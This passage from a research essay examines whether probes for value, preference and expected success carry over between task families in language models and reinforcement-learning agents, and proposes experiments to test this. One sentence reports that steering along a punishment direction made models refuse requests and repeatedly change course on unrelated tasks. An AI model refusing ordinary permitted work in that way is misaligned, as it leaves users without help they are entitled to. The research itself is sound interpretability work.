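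Gemma's result was not clearly negative either. The emotional direction did affect its choices on the combined measure, which cancels out a general aversion to steered zones, although the effect shrank at the greatest steering strengths. In Qwen3-32B, the other exception, the combined effect came entirely from the question about which zone to avoid.

The emotional direction may also be less distinct in Gemma. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) used nine emotional stories to extract a direction for pleasantness from 14 language models, then compared it with behavioural ratings of pleasantness. The direction matched the ratings closely in seven models, while Gemma-27B was in the middle group.

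A direct comparison would use the preference direction and the emotional direction at the same layers and strengths to steer both choices between tasks and choices between zones. If the emotional direction still had little effect on choices between tasks, tone would be a poor explanation of the preference direction's influence.

### Separating value from approval and tone

Researchers can separate these explanations with items for which value, agreement and tone lead to different predictions. For a model that likes mathematics and fiction and avoids harmful requests, as Gemma does, suitable items might include:

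| Item | Value | Agreement | Pleasant tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate instructions for picking a neighbour's lock | Low | High | Neutral |
| The bleak opening of a ghost story | High | Low | Low |
| A warm, grateful request for help with bribery | Low | No claim to judge | High |
| A good mathematics problem in cold, unfriendly wording | High | No claim to judge | Low |

The lock-picking instructions would help separate agreement from value, because the model would accept that they are accurate and still prefer not to write them. True statements that are sad, such as a bad diagnosis, would be less useful. These statements would separate tone from agreement but not agreement from value, since an honest model may well prefer giving a bad diagnosis to telling a pleasant lie.

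Researchers should check the value column separately by having the model choose between these items as tasks and fitting utility scores to its choices, because warm wording might make a request more attractive to the model. If the scores rise along with the probe's reading, the probe may be tracking value correctly, with tone as one of the things the model values. If the reading rises but the choices stay the same, the probe is responding to tone rather than value.

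With enough items, researchers can estimate all three influences at once:

reading = a × value + b × agreement + c × tone + constant

Researchers could design the items so that value, agreement and tone vary independently, as Cho and colleagues did for morality and grammar. If these three variables and the probe's reading are each measured in standard deviations, then a, b and c are the correlations of the reading with value, agreement and tone. A probe that reads only value would have b and c close to zero. The statements should include negated ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes earlier work in which a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixed two signals. One tracked truth in general, and the other separated true from false statements but reversed when the statements were negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separated the two signals. Training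 a value probe on both warm and cold wordings of each task should similarly reduce its reliance on tone.

Removing a direction for pleasant tone would be less conclusive, because tone, like harmfulness, may lie along several directions. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* removed the pleasantness direction from Qwen3-4B, and a newly trained probe for text sentiment still scored 0.907, down from 0.909.

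## Do predictions of reward and success carry over between tasks in reinforcement-learning agents and language models?

A network may keep track of how well things are going, which is different from how much it favours one option over another. The technical term is state value, the reward a system can expect from its present situation onward. If the next rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, then

V = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

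The discount γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and there is no discount (γ = 1), a state's value is the probability of success from that state.

A model may expect to succeed at a task it would not choose. For example, it could be almost certain of adding a column of numbers correctly but still choose to write a ghost story instead. Jiang and colleagues found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed. They took readings along it for 55,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, just before the model began its reply. Requests to extract a figure from a text and return it in a fixed format were among the highest. "Is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* were among the lowest. This order makes sense as a ranking of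 how sure the model is that it can do what the user asks, but would be surprising as a ranking of the tasks it prefers.

In one respect, state value suits a transfer test better than utility scores, because a probability of success has a natural zero and unit. A reading of 0.7 should mean seven successes in ten attempts whether the task is algebra or translation, so researchers can check the zero and the unit in a new task family without mixed pairs.

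### The number an agent learns to output

Many reinforcement-learning agents have two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each possible action, and the critic gives a single number that estimates the value of the current state. The critic helps train the actor. If a step takes the agent from a state with an estimated value of 0.6 to one with an estimated value of 0.8, without a penalty, the step went better than expected, and training makes it more likely in future.

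This arrangement partly determines the answer in advance. The critic's output is usually a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, with the same weights for every family the agent meets in training. If the critic is accurate, that layer must represent state value along one direction and on one scale across those families. A probe trained on rooms with keys would then probably work on rooms with gems, if the agent was trained on both.

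But researchers could delete the critic after training, and the agent would behave exactly as before. The actor might use one rule for keys and another for gems, so finding a shared scale in the critic does not show that the agent uses that scale to choose.

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the actor and critic separate networks and probing only the actor. If the two share layers, researchers can switch off the critic's training in rooms with gems and test the probe there. They can also study an agent that never had a critic, such as one trained to imitate demonstrations.

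State value is also an estimate for the whole room, not for each object in it. If an agent in a room with a key and a gem is about to take the key, the state value mostly reflects the key. To measure what the network computes about the gem, researchers have to show the gem alone.

### A grid-world test

Suppose researchers train many agents on a small board with four keys, which differ only in colour, and four gems, which differ only in shape. The keys are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, as are the gems, and an agent loses a quarter of a point with each step. The researchers assign the points to colours and shapes at random for each agent, so that no visible feature reliably goes with value among both keys and gems.

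Training rooms contain one object, two keys, two gems, or a key and a gem. There are 16 mixed pairs, and in 12 of them one object is worth more than the other. The researchers use six of these 12 in training, so that the agent learns something about how keys and gems compare, and keep the other six for the test.

After training, they place one object at a time four squares from the agent and record the actor's activations. They train a probe to predict an object's points from the activations in rooms with keys, then apply it to rooms with gems. The step penalty provides a second measurement. An agent should walk up to four extra steps for one more point, and if it has a shared value scale, this limit should be the same for choices within a family and between families.

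| What the actor contains | Key probe applied to gems | Held-back mixed pairs | Extra steps for one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scale | Correct ranking, zero and unit | Takes the better object | About 4 in every kind of pair |
| Shared cue | Works only in agents where the cue goes with points in both families | Right when the cue favours the better object | Depends on the cue |
| Family-specific heuristics | No better than chance | A fixed order, such as keys first, or no pattern | About 4 within a family, no stable figure between families |

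If the probe works on the critic's activations but not on the actor's, the agent has a shared scale that it uses only for learning.

Four gems can be ranked in 24 ways, so a useless probe would rank them perfectly by chance in about one agent out of 24. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the test on perhaps 20 agents. With only four keys, a probe could also learn their colours instead of their value, even in a network that has a shared scale. A serious test would use dozens of objects in each family.

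Steering would show whether the actor uses the information the probe decodes. If the researchers add one point's worth of the key direction to the activations for a gem, an agent with a common currency should walk about four more steps to reach that gem.

No one appears to have published this experiment, or any other that trains a value probe on one family of objects in a reinforcement-learning agent and tests it on another family. The nearest studies each cover part of it.

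### Networks trained on economic choices

Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 small networks to choose between goods, as monkeys do between juices. The networks had excitatory and inhibitory units, like a brain, and learned five tasks, including choices between bundles and choices where one offer appeared after the other. Each good had a fixed worth per unit, and the value of an offer was

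value = worth × quantity × probability

A 50 per cent chance of three units of a good worth 2 each has a value of 3, so the network should instead choose four certain units of a good worth 1 each, which have a value of 4. On new trials, the networks chose the better offer more than 90 per cent of the time.

In all five tasks, the main pattern of variation in the networks' activity followed the value of the chosen offer. This could be a common currency, or it may be a result of training the critic, which drew on the same units as the actor. *A Neural Circuit Framework for Economic Choice* (2025), the preprint of the study, says that the critic's output encodes the chosen value "by design". It criticizes an earlier model for having separate actor and critic modules, which is unlike a brain, but that separation would be an advantage in a transfer test.

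The better evidence comes from activity before the choice. When Battista and colleagues removed the connections between the units, the networks could no longer choose, but the remaining activity still encoded the values of the offers. In the preprint, the two main patterns in this activity followed the sum of the two values and the difference between them. The strength of each good's input connections encoded its worth. In 50 further networks trained with different worths for one good, the strength of that good's connections increased in proportion to its worth.

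A value probe might still fail to transfer between goods in these networks. The preprint reports that input connections for the quantity and probability of the same offer were strongly correlated, while those for different offers were uncorrelated. The values of two goods may therefore enter the network along quite different directions, even though the network later compares them. A probe trained on offers of one good could do badly on offers of another at this stage but well at a later stage, when the activity follows the chosen value.

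Battista and colleagues suggest that such a network could learn a new good by changing only its input connections, without changing the comparison circuit. That would be a strong sign of a common currency, since the circuit would be comparing a good it had not been trained on. The networks generalise to new offers, but these are new quantities of familiar goods, so they don't test transfer to a new family. An easy next step would be to treat each good as a family, then train a probe on one and test it on another.

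### Robots trained only to imitate

The closest thing to a transfer test in agents comes from robotics. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models learn to copy demonstrated actions, with no critic and no training to estimate reward.

The researchers collected 1,400 simulated attempts, some successful and some not, at tasks such as opening a drawer or pushing a plate. They gave every step of a failed attempt a value of 0. In a successful attempt, each step's value was 0.99 to the power of the number of steps remaining, so it was 1 at the end and about 0.37 a hundred steps earlier. They trained linear probes to predict this value and scored the probes by the share of its variance they explained.

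| Source of the activations | New attempts at familiar tasks | Tasks left out of the probe's training |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 (robot model) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA (robot model) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (image model) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (image and text model) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Robot's own position | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The probes transfer to unfamiliar tasks, though they perform somewhat worse there. Probes on DINOv2 and CLIP do nearly as well, even though these models control no robot and have no goals in these tasks. Even a random projection, which involves no learning, gets 0.39. Most of the transfer therefore seems to come from what the scene looks like. A plate that has reached its target looks different from one that is still across the table, and visual differences of this kind may be common to many tasks.

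The choice of layer supports this reading. For OpenVLA, the best probe on familiar tasks used a layer of the language model, while the best one on unfamiliar tasks used the part that processes images. The table gives each source's best result across its layers, so the figures somewhat overstate performance.

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step whose values differed by at least 0.2. Probes on Pi0.5 ranked about 92 per cent of these pairs correctly, so their readings depend on more than the task and the time step. Because this control compares moments within one task, it can't show that readings mean the same thing in different tasks.

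The researchers also used a probe to help Pi0.5 choose among 16 candidate movements. Success at pushing the plate rose from 27 to 44 per cent. But the selection procedure also ran each candidate in the simulator and preferred any that completed the task, so the improvement was not due to the probe alone. The improvement also does not show that Pi0.5 uses the information the probe reads when it acts alone.

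### Preferences for colours and shapes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the behavioural study closest to the grid-world design. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on a second object. They produced 298 agents in all. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

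Most of the agents had sensible preferences between unfamiliar objects, though nothing in their training rewarded this. When each object was given a single score, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The preferences depended on the objects' features, with shape generally mattering more than colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross tended to pursue other crosses and, to a lesser degree, other red things. Agents also kept some of their preference for features rewarded in the first stage of training after completing the second.

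Brown and Young could predict these preferences fairly well by treating an object's value as the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. This is what one would expect from a shared scale, and it also predicts that a probe would transfer between colours. Suppose that crosses are worth 3 to an agent and rings 1, while red adds 2 and blue adds nothing:

| Object | Red cross | Red ring | Blue cross | Blue ring |
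|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Reading of a probe trained on red objects | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The probe has learned only that crosses are worth two points more than rings. It ranks the blue objects correctly, but it scores both two points too high, and it scores the blue cross above the red ring although the agent is indifferent between them. The red and blue objects share shapes, whereas a fair test would need families with no features in common, such as red and black crosses and diamonds against blue and green rings and pluses.

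Behaviour can't show whether the agent has a value for each object at all. One network might add up the colour and shape values of each object and compare the totals. In another, every feature might pull the agent directly, so that "cross" on the left and "red" on the right each change the odds of turning left or right. In both cases,

preference for left = (colour + shape on the left) − (colour + shape on the right)

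The second network never computes a total for either object, because it combines the pulls only when choosing a movement. It would still make the same choices as the first network, including between unfamiliar objects.

These agents would be good subjects for a probe. Each stage of training rewarded only one object, so the critic never had to learn the relative worth of two rewarded objects in the same maze. However, Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used a single type of network, whose preference for shapes may not appear in other types.

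### The network that follows the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of an agent with two goals. During training, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

About halfway through the network, 11 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, became active at the location of the cheese. Replacing these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely move at a key junction in 40 per cent of mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to a spot with no cheese.

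These channels affect what the agent does, but they represent where the cheese is. To compare the cheese with the corner on one scale, the network would also need to represent how much reaching each is worth, and the study did not test whether it does.

Three measures of distance predicted whether the agent would go for the cheese with 82 per cent accuracy, against 71 per cent for always guessing that it would. A shared scale could produce this pattern, since a nearby cheese takes fewer steps to reach. However, the straight-line distance to the cheese still helped predict the agent's choice after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. An agent that lowered the cheese's value for each step needed to reach it should ignore straight-line distance, because a cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away. The result fits better with a rule such as "go for the cheese if it looks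 close, and otherwise for the corner".

The clue is not decisive, because the network might value both goals on one scale and use the straight-line distance as a rough estimate of the walking distance. There are also only two goals, too few to form families of options, so a probe can't be trained on one family and tested on another.

### A direction for being on the right track

For language models, there is a direct transfer result. Jiang and colleagues built their direction from a guessing game. A player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. The researchers used another model to write 300 such games with 50 criteria. They took the first paragraph after the player had worked out the criterion and subtracted Qwen's average activations before the criterion was met from those afterwards. They then applied the direction,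 without any refitting, to other material:

| Material | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Games with 25 new criteria | Text before and after meeting the criterion | 0.95 or more, where 0.5 is chance |
| 455 competition mathematics questions | Answers the model was and was not confident about | Above 0.75 |
| 225 programming problems | Correct and damaged solutions | Higher on average for correct ones |

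The first result has the highest score but is the least informative. In every game, the text after the criterion was met came later in the paragraph than the text before it, so a direction that tracked only position would also pass this test.

Position cannot explain the mathematics results. When the researchers asked Qwen whether its answer was correct, the reading was higher for "yes" than for "no", and when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed. The direction therefore doesn't just represent saying yes, whereas the Valence-Assent Axis still might. Readings also fell when Qwen interrupted itself with words such as "Wait". Pushing the activations down along the direction made it change course more often, and pushing them up made it do so less often.

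The programming results suggest that the direction tracks confidence more than the real chance of success. The researchers damaged the solutions in four ways, and the readings dropped most clearly when they shuffled the lines or shortened every variable name to a single letter. Shuffled code normally fails, but code with short names still runs. Bugs and syntax errors, which make a program fail, were harder to detect, so the reading may follow how competent the code looks.

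This helps reconcile the result with Azizian and colleagues' finding that correctness probes failed to transfer across seven tasks. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure of its answers in both geography and law, but is right 90 per cent of the time in geography and 50 per cent in law. A probe that measures the model's confidence would transfer perfectly between the two subjects as a measure of confidence, but badly as a measure of success. This explanation also fits the earlier comparison, in which a direction for answers the model judges correct held up better on new datasets than a direction for correct answers.

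Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, found a similar direction with a different method. They trained several language models in a maze made of emotionally neutral symbols, then extracted one direction for rewarded paths and a nearly opposite one for punished paths. Steering with the punishment direction on unrelated tasks made the models report that things were going badly, express self-doubt, refuse requests and change course repeatedly.

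The same effects appeared in models that had never been trained in the maze, so reward training seems to have used an existing direction. This supports a general signal for how well things are going. It does not yet show that the signal measures expected reward, because the punishment direction also aligns with directions for negative emotions. A gloomy tone could produce self-doubt and refusals without any estimate of success.

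Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied one model of modest size, and that a direction built from one kind of game may include features specific to that game. The direction's transfer to mathematics and code makes it unlikely that such features explain all of the results.

### Do the same neurons predict success in every subject?

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for state value in individual neurons, meaning single activations in a model's hidden layers. They trained a small neural network as a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and to make predictions that agreed across successive steps. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights. With less than 1 per cent of the neurons, the probe predicted success about as well as it did with all of them.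 Xu and colleagues call these remaining neurons "value neurons".

To see whether the same neurons serve different subjects, they trained probes on two sets of mathematics questions (GSM8K and MATH500) and one set of science questions (ARC). They measured overlap as the number of neurons two probes shared, divided by the number that either used. If each probe picked 1 per cent of the neurons at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.5 per cent. The real overlap was consistently above chance and rose sharply as they kept fewer neurons.

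This overlap in neurons is weaker evidence for a shared scale than a transferred probe would be, because two probes can use the same neurons in different ways. Suppose that success in mathematics is predicted by the activation of neuron 1 minus that of neuron 2, and success in science by their sum. The overlap is 100 per cent, but the two directions, (1, −1) and (1, 1), are at right angles. If the activations vary equally and independently, a probe trained on mathematics would not predict success in science. Overlap can also be low when the value is shared, because a network may copy the same value into many neurons and two probes may use different copies.

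Xu and colleagues then silenced the top 1 per cent of value neurons in an early layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a probe trained on mathematics:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.2% | 37.0% | −38.2 |
| GSM8K | 93.0% | 52.8% | −40.2 |
| ARC (science) | 82.2% | 66.2% | −16.0 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% | +3.6 |
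| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% | −3.0 |

Silencing the same number of random neurons in that layer left accuracy on MATH500 at 77.0 per cent. The neurons found using mathematics problems also matter for science questions, but much less for recalling facts.

But these results don't show that the neurons matter because they represent value. Reasoning tasks need long answers, and small disturbances add up. If silencing the neurons gave each token a 0.5 per cent chance of ruining the answer, a 200-token answer would be unharmed 37 per cent of the time, and a five-token answer 98 per cent of the time. General damage like this would look specific to reasoning. Silencing the neurons during long writing tasks that need little reasoning, such as copying out a passage, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

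Xu and colleagues describe the silencing experiments as preliminary causal evidence and point out that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons might also include some of the few with unusually large activations, and those neurons could matter for reasons unrelated to reward.

The predictions may also rest partly on question length, a cue shared across tasks. Before the models began to answer, value neurons predicted success with an average score of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, where 0.5 is chance. Question length alone scored 0.62, and in the smallest model it predicted success better than the value neurons did on both sets. Longer questions tend to be harder in many subjects, so a probe for difficulty could easily rely on the same neurons in all of them.

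### Could expected success be what a preference probe reads?

A language model may prefer tasks that it expects to do well, in which case a preference probe could be reading expected success as another shared cue. To test this, researchers need tasks where preference and expected success don't match. For example, putting a long list in alphabetical order is easy, but the model may not like the task. It may prefer an open problem in mathematics, even though it will probably fail. It may also avoid a harmful request that it could easily carry out.

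Researchers could have a model attempt each task many times to measure how often it succeeds, and separately fit utility scores to its choices. They could then check whether a preference probe still ranks tasks correctly by utility when their success rates are the same. The only direct evidence so far is the favourite-word experiment by Jiang and colleagues, which suggests that the expected-success direction does not set the value of options before a choice, at least in Qwen3-8B.
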